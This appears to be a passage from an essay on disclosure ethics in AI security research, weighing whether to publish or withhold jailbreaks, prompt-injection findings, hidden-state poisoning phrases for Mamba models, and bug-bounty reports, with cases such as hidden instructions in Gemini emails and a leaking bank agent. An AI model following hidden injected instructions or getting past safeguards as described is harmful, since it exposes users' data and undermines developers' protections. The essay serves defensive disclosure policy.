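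The templates are the weak point because a competent programmer could connect them into an automated attack pipeline, although Pan and colleagues stress that they don't form one. Withholding the false documents also makes the defence harder to check. Another team can run the published evaluation code, but it has to write its own false documents, so if its results differ it won't know whether the defence or the documents are responsible. Letting other researchers request the original documents would solve this. Pan and colleagues also don't mention in their ethics statement whether they warned the maintainers of the three programs.

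Russinovich published his method but restricted access to the altered models. He released the method because the attack is conceptually simple, while auditors depend on details that are easier to miss. Restricting the models is consistent with this, because a simple attack can still be expensive to carry out. The largest of his models has about 120 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. He calls the models "directly usable artifacts", and someone could upload a finished one to a public library under a harmless name. The restriction therefore covers producing the altered models, the step that his paper does least to shorten. People who build detectors can still apply for the models and test on them.

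Alotaibi and Ahmed withheld their collection of attacks but published the program that generated it, free for anyone to use or modify. They invite practitioners to generate their own collections and say that engineers without specialist expertise can run the program on a single graphics card. These features are useful in a testing tool, but an unskilled attacker would want them too. On the ladder, they skipped the step of publishing full prompts but published the automated code.

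Withholding the collection of attacks has a modest benefit, much smaller than it might appear. Generating new attacks on a commercial model means sending many suspicious requests to its developer, who may notice and close the account, whereas someone who downloads a finished collection sends nothing until the day of the attack.

Alotaibi and Ahmed didn't warn the developers before submitting the paper. They reasoned that the harmful requests came from public benchmarks, that the program's strategies came from published work, and that they weren't releasing the full collection. The last reason is weak because anyone can regenerate the collection. They also say the program found novel combinations of known techniques, which developers may not have seen. In future work, they intend to notify developers in advance when they find previously unreported attack structures, which seems the better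 rule.

Owiredu-Ashley's decision has the same gap. He withheld the successful prompts because their exact wording could give attackers "operational uplift" without a matching benefit to research. Yet he lists among the released materials a model he trained to write such prompts without refusing. He also lists the conversation logs, which he says record the attacker's prompt in every round. Unless he removed the prompts from the public copy, the logs contain the wording he meant to withhold.

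He told none of the three developers whose models he tested, on the grounds that the general approaches were already in the literature and he had found no new technical vulnerability. This is hard to reconcile with his reason for withholding the exact wording. If the wording adds enough to be dangerous, it would also have helped the developers, and if it adds nothing to what they know, he had little reason to hide it.

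Yona, Sarid and colleagues (2025) leave a similar gap in *In-Context Representation Hijacking*. They won't fully share their harmful examples but promise to publish the scripts that generate the attack text. An author can find such gaps before publication by giving a colleague outside the project only the material planned for release and seeing how much they can recreate in an afternoon.

### Substitutes for open artifacts

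An artifact is the code, data or other material behind a paper's results. When researchers withhold artifacts, they usually offer a substitute so that others can still check the claims or build on them.

Under gated access, the author shares artifacts only with applicants they approve. A careful gatekeeper confirms who the applicant is, asks what they plan to do, has them agree not to pass the files on, and keeps a record. This lets other researchers repeat the work without making the artifacts public.

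Access often depends on one person. Owiredu-Ashley asks researchers to contact him directly, and Alotaibi and Ahmed direct developers to one of the paper's authors. If the researcher in the bank case graduates and her university closes her mailbox, nobody can obtain the six questions, even for a good reason.

An author who decides alone also has a conflict of interest, because the applicant may want to show that the results are wrong. Owiredu-Ashley offers summaries of his withheld objectives to "verified AI safety researchers" but doesn't explain who verifies them or how. Yona and colleagues promise controlled access "as described in our ethics statement", but the statement doesn't describe any. Without written criteria, an author may ignore a student at an obscure university and send the files to an impostor with an impressive letter, with no way to get them back.

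An institution could control access to withheld artifacts instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organization that would vet people who submit jailbreaks and securely host datasets that developers share. It could also vet people who apply for withheld artifacts, though that goes beyond their proposal. Even a well-run vetting process takes time, which is a problem for a company already under attack.

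Reviewers can examine the full material in confidence and report whether it supports the paper. USENIX Security, one of the field's four leading conferences, has a committee for this. USENIX expects authors to make artifacts available during paper review or explain in an appendix why they can't.

Private review can catch a false claim, but readers receive only the verdict and can't build on the withheld material. The developer of an AI product may also repair the model between the experiment and the review. If the prompts then fail, a reviewer can't easily tell whether the repair worked or the result was invented. Dated logs help, but the author produces those too. A review may also not address whether the results are correct. Microsoft, which employs Russinovich, approved his release through its responsible-AI review, but approval to publish doesn't confirm the results.

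A researcher could publish totals without examples, such as six leaks in 300 trials, all through the system's document search. Developers would learn how common the problem is and where to look, but attackers would learn almost nothing.

Readers can't check totals, and a scoring mistake can produce a convincing number. In the AgentLeak tests, the model that looked for paraphrased leaks wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless passages. At that rate, 300 replies from an agent that leaked nothing would produce about 14 apparent leaks, so a reported total of six would not be evidence of a leak. Six exact matches with canaries would be solid evidence. An author who publishes only totals should explain the scoring method, release the scoring code and include a few cleaned examples.

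If the researcher withholds two of her six questions to check the repair, as Transluce's policy allows, she needs to know how often they leaked before the repair. If each leaked in 10% of runs and the developer changed nothing, there would still be about a 12% chance (0.9^20) of seeing no leaks in 20 runs. She would need 29 runs without a leak to bring that chance below 5%.

The reserved questions may also be so similar to the reported ones that a fix that merely blocks the reported wording stops both. They work only once, because the developer can find them in its logs after she runs them on its service. While she withholds them, the engineers lack a third of her examples. That is reasonable for the bank's leak, where four questions are enough to locate the fault, but it would be a poor choice for a flaw that engineers can't yet explain.

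### What a limited-disclosure statement should contain

USENIX Security now requires this statement. Its *Ethics and open science policy* makes sharing artifacts mandatory, and the conference rejects papers that don't comply. The policy allows exceptions for ethical concerns, such as attacks on unrepaired vulnerabilities, but authors must still share everything else. The *Submission instructions* on secartifacts, a website that carries the conference's artifact rules, require authors to justify any omission when they submit the paper. If the reviewers aren't persuaded, the authors must share the artifact or the paper won't be published.

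The statement should list each withheld item by name, as Pan and colleagues do, alongside what the author has published. Readers can then judge whether the published part makes the omission pointless. The published part also needs a permanent archive. USENIX Security requires one and doesn't accept GitHub, where Pan and colleagues keep their code, as do Alotaibi and Ahmed.

Each withheld item needs its own specific reason, preferably one that identifies whom the omission should stop and what work they would still have to do. Happe and Cito examined 54 papers on autonomous hacking agents and found that 57% acknowledged the danger of misuse, while only 15% reported a concrete measure against it. Most described how they had protected their own laboratory, which doesn't protect the people an attacker might target later. Happe and Cito also note that USENIX Security expects authors to list any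 risks they have left unaddressed and to state explicitly that they decided to go ahead.

The statement should give an end date for the secrecy, or an event that will end it, such as the developer's confirmation that every customer has the repair. None of the four papers gives either. Some items, such as instructions for a weapon, should never be published, and the author should say so.

A reader who wants the withheld material needs to know who qualifies for access, who decides, how long a decision takes and where to write. The contact should be an office, since the author may change jobs.

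Authors should record what they reported, to whom and when. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) is a good example. It names OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic, dates the reports to 21 January 2026, and says the process was still under way at submission. The paper still includes prompt templates, but readers can judge that decision because they know when the developers were told. Yona and colleagues write only that they told "multiple frontier labs well in advance of publication", which leaves other developers unsure whether anyone warned them. Alotaibi and Ahmed, like Owiredu-Ashley, at least admit that they told nobody and explain why. Many authors don't do even that. In Happe and Cito's sample, nine papers described deliberately bypassing a model's safeguards, and none mentioned telling the model's provider.

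For the bank case, a complete statement could be quite short:

> This paper explains why the agent showed customers each other's letters, and reports all 300 trials. I have left out the six questions that caused leaks and the program that asked them, because a person with no technical skill could use either on a similar agent that nobody has repaired. The invented customer records and the scoring code are in a permanent public archive. I will publish the questions and the program on 30 April next year, or sooner if the developer confirms that all its customers have the repair. Until then, researchers and companies that run similar agents can apply to my university's research data office, which decides within 14 days, without my involvement, using the criteria in the appendix. I reported the leak to the developer and the bank on 1 March and gave them four of the six questions. The developer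 released a repair on 10 April. The two questions I had kept back caused leaks in 10 of 100 runs before the repair and in none of 100 afterwards. On 20 April I sent CERT/CC a description of the weakness, without the questions, to pass on to other developers.

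## Publishing everything, and what withholding costs

Researchers and companies can apply for the six questions, but most readers of that statement will never see them work and have to take them on trust. People who favour full disclosure usually consider this too great a drawback. They want a paper to include the method, prompts and code so that anyone can repeat the attack.

"Full disclosure" used to imply publishing immediately as well as completely, often before the developer had a fix. But a researcher can delay publication and still leave nothing out. Google's Project Zero, for example, warns the developer, waits, and then publishes detailed reports.

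### Locks, mailing lists and worms

People argued over publishing security flaws long before computers existed. In London in 1851, the American locksmith Alfred Hobbs picked two of the most respected British locks, and critics complained that he was teaching burglars. An 1853 treatise on locks that drew on his work replied that burglars already knew more than a book could teach them, while honest owners needed to know which locks were weak.

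Programmers took the same position in the 1990s. In 1993, Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, an email list where people posted software vulnerabilities in detail, often with working attack code. Many subscribers were frustrated with CERT/CC, which then generally kept reports private until the software's maker had a fix. A maker could put off acting on a private report or dismiss it as theoretical, but this was much harder once working attack code was on a public list.

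The harm in publishing everything became obvious when worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, began to spread across the internet. In October 2001, Scott Culp, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, argued that published attack code had helped people write several of that year's worms, and asked researchers to stop publishing it.

The Slammer worm supported his case. David Litchfield, a British researcher, reported a flaw in Microsoft's database software and waited for the fix, which came in July 2002, before showing demonstration code at a conference. In January 2003, someone released Slammer, which borrowed from that code and infected about 75,000 machines, most of them within ten minutes. Litchfield later questioned whether publishing such code did more good than harm.

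Slammer spread because many owners hadn't installed a fix that was six months old. Project Zero's 30-day wait after a fix would not have protected them. The bank's agent is different because its developer runs it as a service and can fix it for every customer at once. The problem is worse for a model whose weights people have downloaded than it was for Microsoft's database, because nobody can recall or repair the copies.

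### A paper that holds nothing back

In *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) argue for publishing everything. Most language models are Transformers, which can look back at any earlier word. Mamba models instead read a text once, in order, and keep a running summary of fixed size, which reduces the computation needed for long documents. The researchers found short phrases that overwrite much of this summary, so the model loses what it read earlier. They suggest, but didn't test, that an assistant attacked this way might forget which information it had to keep confidential.

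They released the benchmark, data and code, and argue that peer-reviewed publication serves people better than obscurity because developers can assess the risk and design sturdier models. In their view, withholding the work would leave practitioners unaware of a threat that determined attackers could find for themselves.

The exact wording was also part of the evidence in this study. To test whether the model was simply obeying an instruction to forget, Le Mercier and colleagues compared two nearly identical phrases, one saying that earlier material had been deleted and the other that it had been kept. Accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points with the first and 5.4 with the second, so most of the drop came from the form of the phrase. Readers need to see both phrases to judge whether they match, or to try a third.

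Their comparison between designs has a gap that other people can now fill. With no attack, the Mamba model answered only 61.5% of true-or-false questions correctly, where guessing would score 50%. A Transformer of the same size did little better than guessing, so the attack could barely lower its score. The researchers added a stronger Transformer, which scored almost perfectly with or without the attack, but that model had also been trained to follow instructions and the Mamba model hadn't. They knew of no openly available Mamba model of similar size with such training. If someone releases one, anybody can run the published test on it.

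The attack also matters for larger systems. In Jamba-1.7-Mini, a commercial model that combines both designs, adding similar phrases raised the success rate of prompt injections from 49% to 74%. In the smaller of two Llama Transformers, the rate rose from 40% to 51%, while in the larger it fell from 27% to 17%.

Le Mercier and colleagues have since built CLASP, a detector that looks for signs of the attack inside the model. On the résumés they tested, it scored 99.3% on a measure that falls when a detector misses attacks or raises false alarms, and 91.6% on attacks with an unfamiliar structure. Their experience shows that defenders need the real attack, but it is weaker evidence that the attack must be public, because they would have had it without publishing it. Publication lets people with no stake in CLASP try to break it.

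The claim that attackers would find the phrases anyway is convincing for the simple ones, which adapt wording from earlier research and require no access to the model's internals. It is less convincing for the phrases the researchers found by automated search, some of which took up to 100,000 queries. They printed the best of these in full. In their ethics statement, they ask users of the code to practise coordinated disclosure but don't mention warning the makers of the commercial models they tested.

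### What other people can do with the full attack

Suppose the bank researcher publishes only the mechanism, and two companies then sell filters that claim to stop the leak. One blocks 95% of the questions its engineers wrote, and the other blocks 80% of a different set. A buyer can't tell which is better, because the second company may have written harder questions. If both filters were tested on the researcher's six questions and new ones from her program, the figures would be comparable.

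The public can also discover that a defence works less well than its first test suggested. AgentDojo's code was available, so Alizadeh and colleagues could add banking tasks that showed the limits of a defence that had looked perfect.

The developer of the bank's agent can get the six questions privately, but publication would also help the developer's customers. A credit union that had bought the agent could use the questions, and the program that repeats them often enough to catch an occasional leak, to check whether the repair works instead of having to accept the developer's assurance.

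Withholding can also make an honest researcher easier to dismiss. If the developer tells the press that it couldn't reproduce the leak, she can offer only her word and that of whoever reviewed the material in confidence.

### When the developer declines to fix

Researchers usually withhold an attack to give the developer time to fix the flaw, but that reason doesn't apply if the developer doesn't intend to act. In September 2025, Viktor Markopoulos of the security company FireTail reported to Google that its Gemini assistant would follow instructions hidden from the user in an email or calendar invitation. Google declined to treat the problem as a security bug because, it said, an attacker could exploit it only through social engineering (deceiving people). FireTail then published its findings.

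Publication was useful even without a fix. A company using Gemini could strip hidden text from its incoming mail, or choose another assistant, since ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Claude had withstood the same test. Attackers learned little, because this way of hiding text had been public since early 2024. If the technique had been new and hard to discover, FireTail's choice would have been harder, and publishing the mechanism with advice on filtering might have served customers better than releasing a ready-made tool.

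### Two compulsory appendices

Security conferences have had to decide how strongly to favour openness. According to USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers*, USENIX Security 2026 required papers to include two appendices of up to a page each, "Ethical Considerations" and "Open Science", and could reject a paper without review if either was missing.

The ethics appendix required a stakeholder analysis and separate justifications for doing the research and for publishing it. Neither approval from a university ethics board nor precedent in earlier papers was enough.

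USENIX also expected authors to report a vulnerability to the responsible party as soon as they found it, and warned that it might reject a paper if they had not done so before submission and could not justify the delay. It reasoned that attackers may discover a weakness independently, so the developer should hear of it at once. The case for full disclosure starts from the same premise, which alone doesn't settle whether the public should receive the code.

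Authors had to list the paper's artifacts in the open science appendix or justify leaving them out. USENIX's examples of acceptable reasons were licensing restrictions, harm to the people studied, and the need to stop others using an attack "before defenses are deployed".

A researcher who relies on that third reason is asking for a delay, and should release the questions once the bank's developer has repaired the agent everywhere. However, USENIX sets no date and describes no later check, so a researcher who never releases them breaks no stated rule. Read literally, the wording could even justify permanent secrecy when a developer refuses to build a defence, which is when customers most need the information. It would be sensible for a refusal to end the waiting period.

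For sensitive artifacts, USENIX recommends the restricted-access feature of a permanent archive such as Zenodo. The author deposits the files at the time of publication, approves individual requests, and can end the delay later by opening the deposit to everyone. Authors who use the feature to restrict anything that isn't sensitive lose their place at the conference.

The conference calendar also delays publication. Second-round submissions were due by 5 February 2026, and USENIX published the papers on 12 August. A developer who heard about a flaw on the day of the deadline had 188 days before the paper appeared in the proceedings, about twice the 90 days Project Zero allows. First-round authors could ask USENIX to hold their papers until August too. The delay gives developers only partial protection, because authors may post a paper online during review.

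### How the rules differ between conferences

These rules developed quickly. Hantke and colleagues traced them through the conferences' calls for papers and found that USENIX Security first mentioned research ethics in 2013, in a single sentence. The other three leading conferences followed, NDSS in 2015 and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy and ACM CCS in 2017. When USENIX Security made ethics sections compulsory for 2025, it rejected more than 20% of the papers in the first round, mainly because the section was missing.

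The table compares the current requirements at three of the four leading conferences and at AsiaCCS, a smaller one.

| Conference | Ethics discussion | Code and data |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2026 | Required in every paper | Share at submission or explain why not |
| USENIX Security 2027 | Strongly encouraged | Describe how to access them or explain why not |
| IEEE S&P | Required in every paper (2026) | Sharing strongly encouraged after acceptance (2027) |
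| ACM CCS 2026 | Required if the work raises ethical concerns | New open-science policy |
| AsiaCCS 2027 | Expected if the work may raise ethical concerns | Link to them or explain why not |

The IEEE requirement for an ethics section comes from Happe and Cito's comparison of the 2026 rules, which also lists the NDSS ethics section as conditional or encouraged. IEEE S&P has the most relaxed artifact policy in the table because it encourages artifacts without requiring them. Under ACM SIGSAC's *Call for Papers*, CCS authors who are unsure whether their work raises ethical concerns should include the appendix. ACM CCS follows the USENIX 2026 ethics policy for detailed guidance. The AsiaCCS entries come from its own *Call for Papers*.

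The *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) for USENIX Security 2027 drops the compulsory ethics appendix but keeps the one on open science. The organizers expect most established kinds of research to need little ethical analysis, and want to focus on work with new or substantial risks. Some researchers interviewed by Hantke and colleagues had warned that too much regulation would produce empty compliance, with authors asking a language model to write their ethics sections.

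As a result, the burden of explanation has shifted towards authors who withhold. In 2027, an author who keeps an attack program private must always say why, but an author who releases one can submit without discussing misuse. Reviewers can still ask questions and reject a paper on ethical grounds, so an author who releases a program may well have to explain that decision later.

Two other changes favour withholding. USENIX now accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason to keep an artifact from the public, and doesn't mention defences or an end to the delay. It also asks authors to show such artifacts to reviewers in confidence wherever possible.

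### What authors of attack agents report

Happe and Cito's audit of 54 papers on AI agents that hack on their own shows what authors did, mostly before these rules existed. Happe and Cito found 35 of the papers by searching the Scopus database and 19 by following citations to two early papers. Happe scored each one on eleven points, such as whether it acknowledged misuse and what it released. Two language models scored the papers again, and the researchers reviewed every disagreement.

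While 57% of the papers acknowledged misuse, only 15% acted against it. Half published material that attackers could use, with 21 releasing source code and another six printing attack prompts. Only four papers (7%) said that the code was withheld for security reasons or would be shared only with approved applicants. The other 23 didn't mention whether the code was available.

Supporters of openness could point to another of the audit's results. Of the 27 papers that released code or prompts, 41% reported some countermeasure, even if only general advice on hardening a network, compared with 26% of the 27 that released nothing. The second figure would have been lower if Happe and Cito hadn't counted a stated decision to withhold as a countermeasure.

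The comparison is weak evidence about deliberate withholding, because 23 of the 27 papers that released nothing gave no reason. Some researchers may have worried about misuse, while others may have had untidy code, a commercial sponsor or no interest in sharing. The sample is also small, and if releasing code had no connection with offering countermeasures, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance in about 39% of comparisons. Researchers who released material were more likely to acknowledge misuse (70% against 44%), so the more conscientious ones may have both released material and offered countermeasures.

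The audit itself shows one benefit of openness. Happe and Cito list every paper's scores and have published their scoring guide, so readers can challenge individual judgements and catch errors. For example, they give the number of papers with any countermeasure as 17, but the two subtotals add up to 18, which also fits the 33% printed beside the 17.

### What ethics sections cover and leave out

Of the 1,154 security papers from 2024 that Sri Ramulu and colleagues reviewed, 315 discussed ethics, 270 of them in a dedicated section. The most common topic was telling developers about vulnerabilities, which 257 papers mentioned, while 159 weighed risks against benefits in some way, 110 discussed confidentiality and 89 discussed informed consent. Only 56 mentioned complying with the law, and 18 considered whether the burdens of the research were shared fairly.

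Authors wrote most fully about ethics when their studies had human participants. Of 116 such papers, 102 discussed ethics, and all but 17 mentioned an ethics board. These authors have established procedures to describe. Researchers who write attack programs have fewer such procedures beyond reporting the flaw, and neither the usual consent form nor the usual disclosure timeline covers what to publish. Sri Ramulu and colleagues didn't count how many papers explained what they had withheld, but they mention one that left out the brands of vulnerable devices for ethical reasons.

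Sri Ramulu and colleagues also interviewed 24 security researchers, some of whom had served as reviewers or on ethics committees. The interviewees described long discussions with colleagues and projects they had abandoned because they couldn't carry them out ethically. Little of this reached their papers. Sri Ramulu's team suggests that authors lack space and incentives to include it, and abandoned projects don't produce papers. The people who agreed to be interviewed were probably more interested in ethics than most, so their accounts don't show that similar discussions took place for the other 839 papers.

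Reviewers lack the same information. One interviewee thought a reviewer couldn't determine whether research was ethical, only whether the authors "address the ethics issues in their write-up". Another feared that compulsory sections would become boilerplate. Several wanted a body that researchers could consult while planning a study, because the harm may already have happened by the time a paper reaches reviewers.

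Sri Ramulu and colleagues published their codebook and other study materials but withheld part of the data on individual papers because they didn't want anyone to use it to shame those papers' authors. The choice was reasonable, but it makes their results harder to check. After the first 460 papers, a single researcher coded each remaining paper, and the lead author checked a random tenth of the total. Anyone who doubts a figure would have to read the papers again.

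### People who could not have built the tool

The main objection to full disclosure is that a released program reaches people who could never have written it. Of the 54 audited papers, 39 presented their agent as a way to ease the shortage of security testers or make testing available to more people. An agent that lets a small company test itself without an expert also lets an unskilled thief attack that company. Yet only 17 papers listed attackers among the people the work would affect.

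A supporter of full disclosure can answer that it helps unskilled defenders as much as unskilled attackers, since even the credit union with no security staff could run the researcher's program. But if the credit union finds a leak, it still needs the developer to repair the agent, whereas a thief who finds the same leak can use it immediately. That imbalance is a good reason to wait for the repair before publishing, but it largely disappears once every customer has the repair.

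The argument that published attacks lose their value as defenders learn to block them applies to a fixed list of prompts, but not to a program that improves with the models it uses. Only two of the 54 papers acknowledged that future models could make misuse of their agents worse.

Supporters can also argue that someone would soon have built the tool anyway. Whether that excuses a release depends on how soon, because a delay of a few months may give the developer enough time to fix the flaw.

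These answers justify full release in some cases but not others. The simple Mamba phrases are good candidates because they take no skill to use, similar phrases were already public, and no developer can repair the copies of the model that people have downloaded. FireTail's finding is also a good candidate, because waiting would have achieved nothing. An automated hacking agent that works against unrepaired systems is a poor candidate, even if the paper describing it is excellent.

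The bank researcher falls between these cases. The developer has repaired its agent, but similar agents at other companies may still leak. She could publish a copy of the agent filled with her invented customers, along with a version of her program that runs only against that copy. Other researchers could then repeat all 300 trials, and a company selling a filter could test it against the real questions. But a competent programmer could redirect the program at a live bank, and anyone could copy the questions out of it, so she should still wait to publish until other developers have had time to check their agents.

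## Keeping findings in closed channels

The bank researcher can release her program once other developers have checked their agents. Some companies and researchers think a few findings should stay private permanently, because even a general description would help attackers more than it would inform others.

### Findings that may never be safe to publish

Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any harmful request, and the model then gives accurate help in making a biological weapon. Unlike a bank theft, which can be refunded, an epidemic can't be undone. If publishing the method raised the chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people by only one in 10,000, the expected number of deaths would rise by ten. Nobody can measure probabilities that small, so this calculation can't settle a real case, but it shows why "probably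 harmless" is a weak reason to publish.

Publication also protects fewer people when the flaw is in the safeguards of a model that runs on its developer's servers. Only the developer can repair those safeguards, and a private message can reach the others who need a warning, mostly the makers of similar models and a few government agencies. By contrast, dozens of companies may have built an agent like the bank's, and a paper is the practical way to reach them.

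Even a short description can save an attacker work by showing that a search will succeed and where to start it. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin on disclosure rules, experts at AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request they tried. A description saves less time when such jailbreaks are common. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. Describing one more of that kind would reveal little, so the case for complete silence is stronger when the method is unfamiliar.

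The simple Mamba phrases were good candidates for publication partly because nobody can repair downloaded copies of a model, but the harm in that case was modest. Anyone who holds the weights can also retrain the model to drop its safeguards, so the sensitive finding may be what information the model can provide. An attacker who read that a particular free model gives reliable advice on a weapon would know what to download. The finder could still warn the sites that host the files and the developer, who can change the next version. People who decide whether companies may release such weights also need evidence, and an evaluator could report that it had found a dangerous model without naming it.

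### Bounties under non-disclosure agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay outsiders who sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) to look for universal jailbreaks that concern biological weapons. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned its separate rounds into a permanent private programme. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) is also open all year. The table compares their terms.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
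|---|---|---|
| Who may join | People OpenAI selects by affiliation and experience | People whose applications Anthropic accepts |
| Top reward | $50,000 | $35,000 |
| What participants may say | Nothing about their prompts, the model's answers, their findings or their communications | That the programme exists and that they take part in it |
| When the silence ends | No date in the public terms | When Anthropic gives express consent, even if it has already repaired the flaw |

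OpenAI's July notice requires an NDA but does not specify what it covers. The wording summarized in the table comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, the round that opened in April 2026. OpenAI used the same wording in July 2025.

Anthropic's terms are lopsided. A participant needs permission to describe her own jailbreak, but Anthropic may use, share or publish whatever she submits, indefinitely.

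Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Participants see the test questions, which amount to a list of what a weapon-maker would want to know. Anthropic also gives them free access to a copy of its latest model with its current filters, and a participant who described those filters would help other people evade them. Silence about a repaired jailbreak is harder to justify, though a method that no longer works on one model may still work on another, or on the same model after small changes.

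Companies can still publish totals. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats during a week-long challenge in February 2025. Four teams shared $55,000, and one of them passed all eight levels with a single universal jailbreak.

### Sharing among developers

The other closed channel is between the companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in 2023. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes an agreement that its member firms signed in March 2025. So far the participants are the four founders, Amazon and Meta.

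Forum members may exchange three kinds of information: weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to break into a model, and dangerous capabilities. A company that receives a report may use it only for safety and security, for example to improve its filters or its tests. The Forum keeps the scope narrow, excluding cases like the bank agent's leak, so that reports reach the teams working on those risks without burying them in minor problems.

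Members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged security vulnerabilities and whole collections of jailbreaks by February 2026, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum also plans to develop safety tools it considers too sensitive to publish, and to try sharing with other leading AI companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the arrangement but want the Forum to disclose how much its members use it. Without figures, outsiders can't tell whether the companies pass on most of the jailbreaks they learn about or only a handful.

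### Objections to indefinite silence

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept NDAs for working prompts but object to indefinite silence. Coordinated disclosure requires only temporary silence, and the finder can still warn other affected companies privately. The bounty terms prevent the public and lawmakers from finding out how often safeguards fail or how long repairs take. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

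Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object that developers grade reports about their own models. Anthropic, for example, uses an internal rubric and decides at its sole discretion. A company that advertises strong safeguards has a reason to rate a jailbreak as minor, and a finder who disagrees can't show anyone the evidence. They want companies to publish rubrics detailed enough for an outside specialist to apply. That seems reasonable for hacking, but a biology rubric detailed enough to separate useful answers from useless ones might teach an attacker something, so companies might do better to show it privately to independent specialists.

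Barton-Cooper and Gleave's most serious objection concerns other developers. Keeping a dangerous finding from the public is defensible if everyone who could repair the flaw hears about it, and a universal jailbreak may work on several companies' models. They consider it unclear whether a participant may warn a second company. Anthropic bans disclosing any jailbreak "outside of the Program" without its consent, which on a plain reading seems to include disclosure to competitors. Anthropic could pass the warning on through the Forum, but the finder cannot know whether it did, and companies outside the Forum may hear nothing.

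People who aren't accepted into a programme, or who refuse to sign, have few options. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google argues that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, so it relies on feedback buttons in its products. SpaceXAI offers an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

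Anthropic's general bug bounty policy of May 2026 excludes jailbreaks from rewards but gives an address where anyone can report them, so the complaint that outsiders have nowhere to go is slightly too strong in Anthropic's case. However, Barton-Cooper's experience with SpaceXAI suggests that such an address is of little use if nobody answers the reports.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how a private report about a jailbreak led to the suspension of two models. On 9 June 2026, the company released Claude Fable 5, which had strong filters against hacking, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. On 12 June, the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from both. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

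The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that the government's letter gave no specific details and that the company had received only verbal evidence. When Anthropic later tested other models, weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration.

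Anthropic gave Moussouris a copy of the report and asked for her opinion. She told *The Atlantic* (quoted in Willison, 2026) that Fable had refused one request about deliberately insecure code and agreed to a differently worded one. She considered this "the model working as intended" for defence. She said Anthropic was not paying her, but Anthropic did choose whom to ask.

Anthropic then trained a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after a 19-day suspension. Its users could not judge whether the suspension was justified, because the report was private and most of the public evidence about it came from Anthropic.

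SecurityWeek reported that a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator had claimed on X to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had posted screenshots. Anthropic maintained on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the model. The two sides had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was.

### A shared scale and a more open programme

Anthropic drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which Anthropic published as an early draft, runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Four scores determine the level:

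- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily an attacker could discover it

If a jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, its level is 0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it would rate 0 today because every scanner detects it. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in the Amazon report, the report's finding would also rate close to 0.

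The fourth score, for discoverability, gives full marks to a technique that is already public and zero to one that takes months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. This fairly describes the danger on the day of the report, but it means an NDA can lower the severity rating of the flaw it conceals. To learn how much harm a leak would do, a company should also score the jailbreak as if it were public. The scale covers only hacking, and the developer still does the grading, though anyone who has the facts can now check the calculation.

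Anthropic also opened a programme for reporting hacking jailbreaks in Fable 5. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a report without an NDA, publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention no deadline after which the finder may publish without its agreement.

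One argument is that Anthropic is more open about hacking than about biological weapons because of outside pressure, and that severity has little to do with it. The timing supports this, since the programme followed directly from the suspension. But defenders can use a published hacking technique to protect their own software, while hardly anyone outside the AI companies and governments could act on a jailbreak for a pathogen. That is a legitimate reason for stricter rules on biology, but it doesn't explain why those rules should forbid someone who finds a jailbreak from warning another developer.

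### FLARE-AI

A researcher who is free to warn several companies still has to identify each one and fill in a separate form. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and there was little sign that developers shared reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness.

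Their own system, FLARE-AI, produces one standard report from as few as six answers. The reporter then picks the recipients from a list of developers, government agencies and databases. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, reports can go to VINCE, where CERT/CC reviews them and arranges disclosure with the affected companies.

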